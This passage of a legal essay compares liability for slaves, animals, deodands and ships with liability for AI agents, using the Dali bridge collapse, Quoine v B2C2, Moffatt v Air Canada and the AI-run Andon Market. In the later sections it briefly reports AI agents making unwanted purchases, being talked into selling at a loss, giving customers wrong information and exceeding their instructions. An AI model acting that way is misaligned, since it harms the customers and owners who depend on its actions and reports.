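The practical case for this rule is strong, because a foreign owner may be out of reach, unknown or hidden behind several companies, while the ship is in the harbour and worth a lot of money. In November 2026 the tanker *Atlantic Asphalt* hit a river cruise ship docked in New Orleans with about 240 people on board. According to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Denies Release of Tanker as Owners Seek to Limit Liabilities* (2026), claimants had filed thirteen lawsuits by 24 November, and a federal judge had refused to let the tanker leave. But judges also used the doctrine in cases where this reason did not apply. The owners of the *Malek Adhel* were a known New York firm and came to court to defend their brig.

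### The ship's value as a limit: the *Dali*

Maritime law also protects owners. Swayne noted that in the Middle Ages an owner's liability ended if the ship was lost or if he abandoned it to the creditors, which resembles the Roman option of surrendering a slave. Congress adopted a version of this rule in the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851. An owner can ask a court to cap total liability at the ship's value after the accident, plus any freight charges due for the voyage. The main condition, according to Chesapeake Bay Magazine, is that the owner had no "privity or knowledge" of the negligence or defect that caused the accident. When the owner is a company, courts look at what its managers knew or should have found out, so a deckhand's carelessness alone does not remove the cap.

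The cap depends on what the ship is worth after the wreck, so a worse wreck leaves less money for the victims. If the ship sinks, the fund may hold little more than the freight. Congress later required owners of seagoing ships to add money for deaths and injuries when the fund is too small.

On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power as it left Baltimore and struck a support of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. Fortune (2024) reported that the owner, Grace Ocean, and the manager, Synergy Marine, both based in Singapore, petitioned within a week to cap their liability. They calculated the cap roughly as follows.

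| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Value of the ship before the accident, at most | 90.0 |
| Minus repairs, at least | 28.0 |
| Minus salvage, at least | 19.5 |
| Plus freight for the voyage | 1.2 |
| **Cap claimed** | **43.7** |

Officials expected a new bridge to cost between $4.3 billion and $5.2 billion, according to the ABA Journal. Claimants share a limitation fund in proportion to their losses. At the lower estimate, the fund would have paid about one cent on the dollar even if the bridge had been the only loss.

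A trial on the cap was due to begin on 1 June 2026. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the judge, James Bredar, was to decide whether the companies' negligence had contributed to the accident, whether the *Dali* was unseaworthy, and whether the companies were personally at fault. Federal investigators had traced the blackout to a single loose signal wire. Maryland and the families of the dead also objected that Synergy was not an owner and so could not use the act. In January Bredar let Synergy's request go ahead for the time being, Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

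He never had to answer these questions, because the companies settled most of the claims. In October 2024 they agreed to pay the federal government $102 million. In May 2026 they settled with Maryland for $2.25 billion, more than fifty times the cap they had claimed. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026) says the state had considered the companies' resources, including their insurance limits. This suggests that the insurance affected the final figure more than the value of the damaged ship did, although the risk of losing at trial may also have lowered what Maryland would accept. The companies also settled with the families on undisclosed terms. The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (2026) reports that only 11 of the original 54 claims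 remained by 1 June, and Bredar postponed the trial indefinitely.

On 25 August he dismissed most of those as well, for a reason unrelated to the cap. Under a 1927 Supreme Court decision, people usually cannot sue over money they lost because someone carelessly damaged another person's property. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*, lists longshoremen, a sugar business and a publisher among those whose claims failed. Four claims for damaged cargo survived, along with the city's claim for a water main under the river. Baltimore County can still try to prove that it had a property interest in the waterways and shoreline it says the debris damaged.

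By late 2026, no court had decided whether the owners of the *Dali* could limit their liability. Federal prosecutors had charged Synergy and one of its superintendents with offences related to operating the ship and giving investigators false information. Baltimore's lawyers argued that a conviction would prevent the owners from limiting their liability. The companies also sued the shipbuilder, Hyundai, alleging that the ship's design was "fatally flawed". A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed the suit in August, and the companies appealed, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*.

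### England: the owner behind the ship

English judges have rejected the idea that the ship is a separate party. In 1987 a fire broke out in a hold of the *Indian Grace*, which was carrying munitions from Sweden to India. The crew threw part of the cargo overboard, and the Indian government claimed that heat had ruined the rest. It sued the shipping company in India over the missing part and won about £7,200. Before that judgment, it had also begun an action in rem in England for the whole cargo, worth about £2.6 million.

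An English statute of 1982 bars a claimant who has won abroad from suing again on the same claim against the same party. The Indian government argued that the parties were different, because it had sued a company in India and a ship in England. The House of Lords rejected this argument in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, decided in October 1997 and reported in 1998, so the second action failed. According to CaseMine's *Republic of India and Others v. India Steamship Company Ltd*, the judges considered the ship's role as defendant a legal fiction that later cases had overtaken. Once the claimant has served the papers on the ship, the owner is the real defendant.

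The facts fit this conclusion. The Indian government had served its papers on a sister ship, which had not carried the munitions. English law allows this because both ships belong to the company that owes the money. Serving a sister ship would make little sense if the claim were against the ship itself as the wrongdoer.

Maritime liens are harder to explain as a way of suing the owner for a debt. If the *Heron*'s owner sells it after the collision and the fisherman then has it arrested, the buyer stands to lose the ship despite having done nothing wrong and owing the fisherman nothing personally. The seller is responsible for the collision but no longer owns the ship. The American doctrine explains the lien more easily, but American judges have ignored it when it was inconvenient. In 1960 the Supreme Court let a judge move a case about a sunken barge to another city, even though the barge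 was not there, because the suits against the barge and its owner were really one dispute.

### From pirate ships to family cars

American governments also bring actions in rem to take property used in a crime. This is civil forfeiture, and as in *The Palmyra*, it usually does not require a conviction. Governments still use it against ships. In January 2026 the United States seized the tanker *Bella 1* after chasing it across the Atlantic, and accused its operators of carrying Venezuelan and Iranian oil in breach of sanctions. The Maritime Executive's *Russian Owner of Notorious Tanker Challenge US Sale as It Reaches Scrappers* (2026) reports that the government sold it for $9.1 million under a court order made in April, while the case was still sealed. A Russian company that says it acquired the tanker on 17 December 2025 filed a claim in October. That month, the buyer resold the ship to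 a scrapyard in Bangladesh for nearly $20.8 million. If the Russian company did own the tanker, the court ordered the sale of its property before there was any public notice of the case.

Most civil forfeitures involve property much smaller than a tanker. *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996) concerned a car that John Bennis and his wife, Tina, owned jointly and had recently bought for $600. Detroit police caught him in it with a prostitute. A judge declared the car a public nuisance and ordered it forfeited, without compensating Tina Bennis for her share. She argued that she had not known what her husband would do with it. The Supreme Court ruled against her five to four, relying on a line of cases that included the *Palmyra* and the *Malek Adhel*.

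Justice Anthony Kennedy, who dissented, accepted forfeiture without fault for ships because their owners were often on the other side of the world. He saw no such need with cars, whose owners courts can easily reach. Tina Bennis's case supports his argument. She lived in Michigan and was in court, so the state did not need to treat the car as an offender to find its owners. In 2000 Congress protected innocent owners in most federal forfeitures, but that law does not bind the states.

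Even when an innocent owner has a defence, using it may take a long time. Halima Culley's son was driving her car in Alabama in 2019 when police stopped him, found marijuana and a gun, and seized the car. Police also seized Lena Sutton's car after finding drugs in it while a friend was using it. Alabama law protected innocent owners, and both women eventually got their cars back, Culley after twenty months. They argued that the Constitution entitled them to an early hearing on whether the police could keep the cars in the meantime. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Constitution required only a timely forfeiture hearing. The owner of an arrested ship can usually get it back within days by giving security. Alabama also let car owners post a bond, but it had to be double the car's value.

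## The contradictions these regimes shared

A Roman master could lose a slave who committed a theft, even if the master knew nothing about it, and Tina Bennis lost her share of a car because of what her husband did in it. The table compares how lawmakers and judges handled contracts, compensation, punishment, knowledge and transfer in the main cases.

| | Whose contract is it? | Who pays for harm, and up to what limit? | Who bears the cost of punishment? | Whose knowledge matters? | What happens on sale, hire or release? |
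|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave in Rome | The slave's, but the creditor sues the master | The owner, up to the slave's value if he knew nothing | The owner | The owner's, which can remove the limit | Claims for harm follow the slave |
| Slave under Hanafi law | The slave's, if he has a licence to trade | The owner, who can hand over the slave instead | The owner | The owner's, if he sells or frees the slave after an injury | An owner who knew of the injury pays in full |
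| Slave in the American South, outside Louisiana | The owner's, or nobody's | The owner for some carelessness, but usually nobody for deliberate harm | The owner or the taxpayer | The slave's for crimes, the owner's for many fines and damages | States divide the losses differently between owner and hirer |
| Ox in Exodus that kills a free person | None | An owner who had a warning, with his life or a ransom | The owner | The owner's | No rule |
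| Dog or horse in England today | None | The keeper, without a limit | The owner, if a court orders a dog's destruction | The keeper's | The claim stays with the keeper at the time |
| Deodand | None | Nobody pays the family | The owner, up to the object's value | Nobody's, in principle | The Crown can take the object from a buyer |
| Ship in American law | The ship's, and usually the owner's | The ship, with a cap for an owner who is not at fault | The owner | The crew's for fault, the owner's for the cap | The claim follows the ship |

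Six contradictions recur in these rules. Three arise for anything that someone owns, even a cart. One arises when an owner profits from work he does not supervise, and two arise only for a being that can think or suffer.

### Contradictions that arise even for a cart

A rule that limits an owner's loss to the value of a thing ignores how much harm the thing did. In 1837 Robert Cocking, a stuntman at Vauxhall Gardens in London, died when his parachute failed to open. The parachute became a deodand, though it was probably worth little. Kirton-Darling notes that a fund for Cocking's widow applied for it and received it. The cap that the *Dali*'s owners claimed would have covered only about a hundredth of the cost of replacing the bridge the ship destroyed.

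The mismatch arises because lawmakers measured liability by what the owner had at stake rather than by what the victim had lost. In *The Common Law* (1881), the future Supreme Court justice Holmes reports that members of Congress defended the shipowners' cap of 1851 by arguing that a merchant who puts part of his property into a risky venture should be able to lose only that part. That limit is reasonable towards a lender, who can ask what the ship is worth and charge more interest, but much less so towards people working on a bridge, who never agreed to the risk.

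Punishment caused a different problem, because the loss fell on the owner. Slaves and ships could own nothing, so a court could take only the slave's labour or life, or the ship itself, and these belonged to the owner. If the state compensated him, taxpayers bore the loss instead.

The loss an owner faced helped enslaved defendants by giving him a reason to pay for a lawyer. The historian A. E. Kier Nash argued that Southern appeal courts protected Black defendants better before the Civil War than after Reconstruction. Fede, in *Toward a Solution of the Slave Law Dilemma* (1984), suggests that if Nash is right, protection may have declined partly because owners no longer had money at stake.

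Responsibility also becomes unclear when an owner sells, hires out or releases what he owns, because one person may then control it while another owns it. Holmes imagines a leased ship, the *Ticonderoga*, whose captain carelessly hits another ship. The lessee chose the captain, so the owner is not to blame and owes nothing personally, but a court can still sell his ship to pay for the damage. If a stable hires out a horse and wagon and the customer runs someone down, however, nobody can seize the horse and wagon.

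A claim that follows the thing to a new owner protects victims from owners who sell quickly, but it can ruin an innocent buyer. Under the old rules on deodands, if a horse kicked a man and was sold before he died of the injury, the Crown could take it from the buyer. A claim that stays with the seller is fairer to the buyer, but the seller may have gone abroad or spent the money. When a slave was freed, the law also had to settle who was responsible for his old debts and who was entitled to his old earnings. A Roman victim could sue a freed slave for a theft committed in slavery, but Virginia's judges did not let freed people claim the profits of their work while enslaved.

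### Independence and the reward for not knowing

Slaves and ship's captains were especially valuable to owners when they could work without supervision. But the less an owner supervises an agent, the harder it is to say that harm the agent causes is the owner's fault. In 1835 Alabama's supreme court held that an owner was not liable for a slave's carelessness if the slave was neither working for him nor under his authority at the time. The trial judge had told the jury that a slave was never legally beyond his master's authority, which would have made the owner liable, but the supreme court applied the ordinary rule for employers. Tushnet notes that the court recognised that victims would get nothing, since they could not collect damages from a slave.

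Many rules also made owners, such as Roman masters and American shipowners, more liable if they knew what was going on. This was fair, because an owner who watches and does nothing is more to blame than one who had no idea. But it also let an owner who expected bad news save money by not asking. Roman aristocrats already had a reason to keep their distance, because according to Pelloso they looked down on trade, and the *peculium* let them profit from it without taking part directly.

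The problem arises for things as well as for slaves, because a cart that cannot act on its own has a driver who can. Courts can reduce it by asking what the owner should have found out, as they do with shipowning companies.

### Contradictions that need a mind

Judges treated enslaved people as able to think when they were accused of crimes, but often not when they claimed rights. In 1821 Mississippi's judges tried to be consistent, reasoning that if a slave could commit murder, killing a slave could also be murder. In 1859 the same court dismissed that decision as based on "unmeaning twaddle". It held that the common law did not deal with slaves at all, so a slave could not commit the common-law crime of raping another slave. This protected the defendant and left the victim without legal recourse.

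This contradiction arose because slaveholders needed slaves to obey the law but would have had less power over slaves who could make contracts, testify or inherit.

Nobody faced this difficulty with a ship, because judges who blamed a ship were thinking of its crew. An old Scottish law text quoted by Holmes did not allow the forfeiture of a mill whose wheel had killed a man, because "ane dead thing may do na fellony". But the king could take a headstrong horse that had carried its rider into the water and drowned him, though not a tame one that the rider had spurred in. So the Scots were willing to call a horse guilty, but this did not conflict with any idea that a horse could make contracts or inherit.

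Protecting a being that can suffer also limits what its owner may do with it. *Slave Law in the American South* (Tushnet 2003), a book about Lydia's case, explains that slaves' humanity limited the law that made them property. When the two conflicted, masters looked to the courts, and in Lydia's case Ruffin upheld the master's power. Under Islamic law, by contrast, a judge could force an owner who had badly injured a slave to sell him, which protected the slave by ending that owner's rights. Animals raise the same problem because they feel pain. A ship feels no pain, so a rule against sinking one's own ship protects sailors, lenders and insurers rather than the ship.

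### Was slave law contradictory at all?

In *The Peculiar Institution* (1956), the historian Kenneth Stampp argued that the phrase "human property" contradicted itself and that no legislator or judge could avoid the contradiction. He still concluded that in law a slave was less a person than a thing. If Stampp meant a logical contradiction, he went too far, because someone can be both a person and a thing if, as Kurki proposes, a thing is whatever people can own. But judges had different rules for persons and for property, and they had to choose between them.

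According to Tushnet, judges at first decided how to treat slaves by comparing them to something else. In disputes over sales they compared slaves to brood mares, horses and dogs, and in other cases to adults, children or lunatics. They treated slaves as movable goods when they wanted a dead man's creditors paid, and as land when they wanted to preserve his heirs' way of life. Later, judges developed a separate law of slavery and relied less on such comparisons. Louisiana's code declared that slaves were movable by nature but immovable by law.

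In a 1981 book, which Fede quotes, Tushnet traced the problem to Southern society itself. Masters claimed power over a slave's whole life, whereas an employer in a market economy buys only a worker's labour. Slave law therefore contained "two distinct and inconsistent sets of ideas", and a judge could use whichever gave the result he wanted. Ruffin's decisions fit this account. In the case of the hirer who shot Lydia, he described a slave as having no will of his own, but in the case of the railway that killed Ponton's brakeman, he applied a rule made for free workers. But most reviewers criticised the book. One complained that Tushnet had made the law look coherent by playing down differences between places, periods and judges.

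Fede sees little contradiction in the law's treatment of slaves as both property and people. In his view, the law defined slaves as property without rights. When lawmakers recognised them as people, they mostly added duties and legal disabilities, and when they restrained masters, they did so for what they saw as the public interest. Amy's case supports him, since being recognised as a person brought her only a prison sentence. So does Lydia's, since only her owner could have sued Mann for damages. Suits for freedom fit less well, because the enslaved person made the claim. Fede could reply that a court that upheld such a claim decided that the person was no longer a slave, or had never lawfully been one.

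Johnson (1997), in *Inconsistency, Contradiction, and Complete Confusion*, describes Fede's position as a charge of outright hypocrisy. Thomas Morris, whose book Johnson was reviewing, found inconsistency but no underlying contradiction. Morris thought Southern law was changing slowly and unevenly when the Civil War interrupted it, and that slavery might otherwise have become another form of dependent labour. Johnson saw "complete confusion" and argued that lawyers, owners and enslaved people shaped the law through local disputes, often without any consistent theory.

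Fede is best at explaining who gained from the rules. He explains less well why courts in six Southern states upheld wills that let slaves choose freedom while Alabama's court rejected one. Morris and Johnson explain that difference better.

Pelloso denies that there was a paradox in Rome. The word *persona* originally referred to an actor's mask, and he describes slaves, sons and fathers as playing different legal roles. Roman lawyers did not start from a general capacity that every free person had and every slave lacked. A son, like a slave, could own nothing while his father lived, although he could expect to become independent one day, which a slave could only hope for.

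White Southerners had no comparable system of roles for free adult men, so slavery conflicted more sharply with the rest of their law. Fede quotes a reviewer who saw "two mutually contradictory systems of law" in the South, the common law and the law of slavery. Pelloso is convincing about how Romans classified people, but his argument does not solve the practical problems. A Roman landlord whose tenant's slaves had burned down a farmhouse could recover only what the slaves were worth.

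### Holmes: from revenge to limited liability

Holmes offered a more general explanation for odd legal rules. People make a rule for one reason, that reason disappears, and later lawyers find a new reason to keep it. He thought the limit on an owner's liability had developed this way.

Gaius had justified noxal surrender by saying that a master should not lose more than the slave himself. Holmes replied that Gaius had the history backwards, and proposed this sequence:

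1. Victims wanted revenge on the slave, animal or object that had hurt them, much as someone kicks a door that has pinched his finger. The owner had to hand it over, but owed nothing himself.
2. An owner who wanted to keep it could offer money instead.
3. Payment became normal, and lawyers began to see surrender as a privilege that limited what the owner owed.
4. Roman lawyers made shipowners and innkeepers pay for wrongs by their staff, including free employees. For the first time, one person had to answer for another who could also be sued, and Holmes traced modern vicarious liability to this change.

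Holmes's best evidence that liability did not depend on the owner's fault is that the victim sued the current owner, rather than whoever was in charge when the harm happened. The owner of a wild animal even stopped being liable when it escaped, which was when it was most dangerous. Holmes found a similar idea in an English report of 1333, which said that if my dog killed your sheep and I offered you the dog straight away, you had no further claim.

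Holmes saw the same pattern in maritime law, where an owner could end his liability by giving up the ship and its freight. Sailors lost their wages if the ship was lost, but they could claim against any part of the wreck that survived. This makes sense if the ship itself owed them the money. Holmes accepted that seizing a ship is useful when its owner is abroad, but he thought this explained why the practice had survived, not how it began. He did not think a strange origin made a rule bad, only that it gave lawyers a reason to check whether the modern justification was sound.

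Later scholars have questioned the link between ancient revenge and English law. Holmes relied on King Alfred's late ninth-century laws, which required owners to surrender cattle that had wounded someone and trees that had killed someone. Jurasinski, in *Noxal Surrender, the Deodand, and the Laws of King Alfred* (2014), doubts that these rules survived from folk custom and suggests they owed something to the first five books of the Bible. Hockstad, in *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England* (2023), describes the surrender of the object as a ransom to prevent revenge killings, so its purpose was more to keep the peace than to satisfy anger. Kirton-Darling cites the historian Sutton, who thinks deodands may have begun as compensation and only later become forfeitures.

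Holmes quotes the Athenian orator Aeschines, who said that his city banished stones and pieces of steel that had killed a man, and Hockstad also reports that Greeks put such objects on trial. According to a summary on a medievalist's blog, *The Ox That Gored, Jacob J. Finkelstein*, Finkelstein argued that deodands and animal trials belonged to Christian Europe and that no "primitive" society had such laws, which is too strong given the Greek evidence. Esther Cohen criticised him for defining a trial too narrowly.

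Holmes's argument about Rome still holds despite these objections, because it depends on whom a Roman victim could sue. His account of England is weaker, since Alfred may have borrowed from scripture. The cap on shipowners' liability may also come less from ancient ideas of revenge than he thought, because Congress had its own commercial reason for adopting it in 1851.

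## How existing law treats AI agents that buy, sell and cause harm

Since April 2026, an AI agent called Luna has run Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles, prints and games. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents fail, signed the lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna chose the stock, set the prices and interviewed the staff by phone. It also ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan.

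In August Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. By December it had moved to Claude Fable 5.2, as a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows. Anthropic develops Luna's model and Andon Labs deploys it. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs is also the legal employer of the shop's two full-time workers.

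### Two broken mugs

In June two doctors, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy two mugs at the shop. Customers pick up a phone and ask Luna for what they want, as Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes. Luna was offline that day, and the attendant had no authority to take payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails and failed payment links, and the mugs arrived broken.

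The buyers cannot sue Luna because it is not a legal person. Luna is also not an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent agrees to act for the principal and under the principal's control (quoted in Kolt 2025, *Governing AI Agents*). Software is not a person and cannot agree to anything in the sense the law requires. American law instead treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a sale that Luna makes is Andon Labs' own sale. Virginia's judges similarly treated slaves' bargains as acts of the owner.

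The buyers' claim is therefore against Andon Labs, under ordinary sales law. They can ask for their money back unless the mugs left the shop well packed and the contract made the buyers bear the risk of breakage in transit.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that California and nearly every other state have adopted, software can form a contract even if no human reviewed what it did. A shop can therefore be bound by a sale that no human there knew about. The Act's term for such software is "electronic agent", which means only an automated tool. The Act also protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with one. Someone who orders ten mugs instead of one can cancel if they act promptly and the software gave them no chance to correct the error. The software's owner gets no such protection from the software's mistakes.

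### A thousand toilet covers

In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed cases like that of Andon Labs, which might have refused to pay for the toilet covers on the ground that nobody there wanted a thousand. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* is a template for national legislation and binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. According to a UNCITRAL working paper, the commission thought the model law was necessary because people had questioned whether such contracts were valid. Their doubts arose because it can be hard to explain what an autonomous system did or to trace the result to anyone's will.

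Article 7 of the Model Law lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not agreed, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system to perform it. UNCITRAL adds that nobody can deny this attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". Andon Labs, not Anthropic, would have to pay for the toilet covers because Andon Labs was using Luna to buy supplies.

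Article 8 makes an exception for actions that the user could not reasonably have expected. The other party cannot rely on such an action if they knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. A wholesaler who receives an order for a thousand covers has no reason to suspect a mistake, since wholesalers sell such things by the thousand, but would have reason to suspect one if a single small shop ordered ten million.

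The result is close to the Roman rule on people who lent a ship's captain far more than he needed for repairs. Businesses that want more certainty can write their own rules into their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms drafted for the European Law Institute. The Institute had not approved them when the May draft was circulated.

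An agent can make a bad bargain without acting unexpectedly. Before opening the shop, Andon Labs worked with Anthropic on an office shop run by an earlier agent, Claudius, and staff talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. An owner who lets software negotiate has to expect customers to haggle with it.

### Whose knowledge counts? *Quoine v B2C2*

A party who makes a serious mistake about a contract's terms can sometimes escape the contract if the other side knew of the mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply this rule to a contract made by two computer programs.

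Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software written by a Mr Boonen. He had programmed the software to offer ether at about ten bitcoins each whenever the exchange had almost no other orders. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems caused that situation. Quoine's platform then automatically closed out some customers' positions and bought ether for them from B2C2, whose offer, at about 250 times the market rate, was the best available. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

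Quoine asked the judges to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal, when B2C2 would have seen that something was wrong. The majority thought this artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without any such meeting. They asked instead whether the programmer, Boonen, had written the software knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and had meant to exploit this. They concluded that he had not. They also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would behave, not about the terms of the trades. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. Lord Mance dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of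 the trades.

Critics had objected that a programmer cannot know of a mistake that someone else will make months later. The majority replied that he need only foresee the kind of mistake. They also took into account anything the programmer or the person running the software learned before the contract was made.

This approach is hard to apply to Luna. Suppose a supplier types $4 instead of $40 as the price of a case of candles, and Luna orders fifty cases for $1,800 less than the supplier intended. If a human buyer had spotted the error and kept quiet, the supplier could probably cancel. But nobody at Anthropic or Andon Labs ever thought about candles. The majority also tied their reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, and a language model may not. Luna's records might even include a note that the price looked like a typing error, and *Quoine*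 does not settle whether Andon Labs would then count as knowing about the error. Mance's question would be easier to answer, since any reasonable shopkeeper would notice a price cut of 90 per cent.

### The airline and its chatbot

Owners can also be liable when their software gives people wrong information. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly indicated that he could book a full-price ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

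Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a phrase that press reports later attributed to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a human employee, because employers are liable for what their staff carelessly tell customers.

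*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, cites an American case from 1972 that applied the same principle. The judges remarked, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed.

The tribunal's finding of carelessness has a weaker basis. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the information was accurate, but the tribunal heard no evidence about the chatbot's development or testing. McCarthy Tétrault suggests that the airline might have defended itself with such evidence. A better-prepared company could perhaps show that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and that no reasonable testing would have caught the error. Its customer would then have no claim for negligence, even though the answer was just as wrong.

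### A falling mirror

Suppose Luna orders hooks that are too weak for a heavy mirror and tells the attendant to hang the mirror by the door. It falls and breaks a customer's wrist, and her medical bills come to $20,000. The customer has several possible claims.

| Claim | Against | What she has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Andon Labs | It did not take reasonable care in choosing, instructing or checking Luna, and this caused the injury |
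| Vicarious liability | Andon Labs | A human employee, such as the attendant, was careless at work |
| Product liability for the hooks | Their maker or seller | The hooks were defective, and not merely wrong for this mirror |
| Product liability for the AI | Anthropic, and perhaps Andon Labs | The AI system counts as a product and was defective |

If a human manager had carelessly ordered the wrong hooks, the customer would only have to prove the manager's carelessness to hold Andon Labs vicariously liable. But vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer, and Luna is software, which owes nobody a duty of care. The customer must instead show that a person or company behind Luna was careless. Southern judges compared slaves to free servants, so an owner could be liable for a slave's careless driving. Courts have not generally compared AI agents to employees, although some scholars have proposed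 it.

In this case she would have a good chance. Luna had lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs reported on failures like these, so, like the owner of an ox known to gore, it could hardly claim to have had no warning. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further in *Law at the Speed of AI*, arguing that a company need only foresee the general kind of harm, and that published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions make such harm foreseeable for everyone who deploys one. They have an interest in finding the risk large because they are promoting a system for registering and controlling AI agents, but courts do normally define foreseeable harm this broadly.

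But foreseeability alone is not enough. If Andon Labs had tested Luna carefully and had a person review every order that affected safety, it might have taken reasonable care. If so, the customer would have to pay her own bills unless she could hold the attendant or the maker of the hooks liable.

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling a human agent will work for AI agents. An employer can offer a bonus, monitor the work and sue for disloyalty. But software may make decisions that nobody can interpret, faster than anyone can check them. Kolt imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000, the sum Luna received, and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website. That instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any website, when it must ask permission and whether it can delegate work to other agents. The question of delegation matters in Luna's case because Andon Labs' businesses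 use a lead agent with subordinate agents for buying, customer messages and deliveries, so the order for the hooks might not have come from the lead agent.

Kolt's worry about speed matters less for an agent that runs a shop than for one that makes thousands of trades a minute. Somebody could read Luna's orders every evening. But a business that has to check every agent this way saves much less by using them. Courts will have to decide how much checking reasonable care requires.

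Under product liability, a maker is generally liable for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. American courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical goods and have disagreed about whether it covers software. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated some features of a chatbot app as a product and let a mother pursue product claims against the company, Character.AI, over her son's death. The customer at Andon Market would also have to show that a defect in the model, and not Andon Labs' instructions, led to the wrong hooks.

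### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (California Civil Code, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The governor signed the bill, AB 316, in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and the law has been in force since January 2026.

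California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, reports no known case of a defendant winning with this argument. Its main example of an attempt is the Air Canada case, which the airline lost. Business groups feared that the bill would also stop companies from presenting relevant evidence about how an AI had behaved. The final text addresses this concern by expressly allowing evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable and on other people's share of the fault.

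The statute therefore changes less than it seems to. It prevents companies from shifting the blame to software, but it does not make anyone liable without fault. Andon Labs could not tell a Californian jury that Luna acted alone and so nobody else is responsible. But it could still argue that it had no reason to expect an error over hooks, or that the manufacturer had overstated how much weight they could hold. The committee noted that claimants must still prove every part of their case.

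### Europe: defective software, with or without fault

The EU has gone further on product liability. Directive 2024/2853 covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Under Article 7(2), which Blycha and colleagues cite, judges assessing whether a product is defective also consider its ability to keep learning after release.

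Andon Labs also has an AI-run café in Sweden, where these rules could apply. Suppose an updated agent there, first put into service in 2027, sets a coffee machine to a dangerous temperature and a customer is burned. Andon Labs could be liable as the system's manufacturer, because the directive treats companies that build a product for their own use as manufacturers. Anthropic could also be liable if its model was a defective component.

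The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. Someone in Moffatt's position, whose only loss was overpaying for a ticket, could not claim compensation under it.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault, for example in a claim against a business that used an AI system badly. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. These claims remain under each country's own law, so a victim may find it easier to sue the maker of an AI agent than the business that gave it poor instructions.

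### Laws that deny AI personhood

Some American states have passed laws to keep AI systems from becoming legal persons. In 2022 Idaho barred personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded a similar list from its definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, animals, plants, bodies of water and the weather.

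No American court had declared an AI system a person, so these laws prevent something that had not yet happened. The lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about claims on behalf of rivers and animals. There is also a practical argument for the laws. The California committee quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns that AI personhood could let companies that profit from AI avoid liability for the harm it does. If Luna were a person with no money of its own, Andon Labs might tell the injured customer to sue Luna.

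The laws give an AI system neither rights nor duties, so Luna is not in the position of Tom, the enslaved man whom Virginia hanged for theft. They also do not directly address companies managed by AI systems. A company is already a legal person, and the Artificial Intelligence Company in Delaware's draft act would rely on that status.

### Agents that act against instructions

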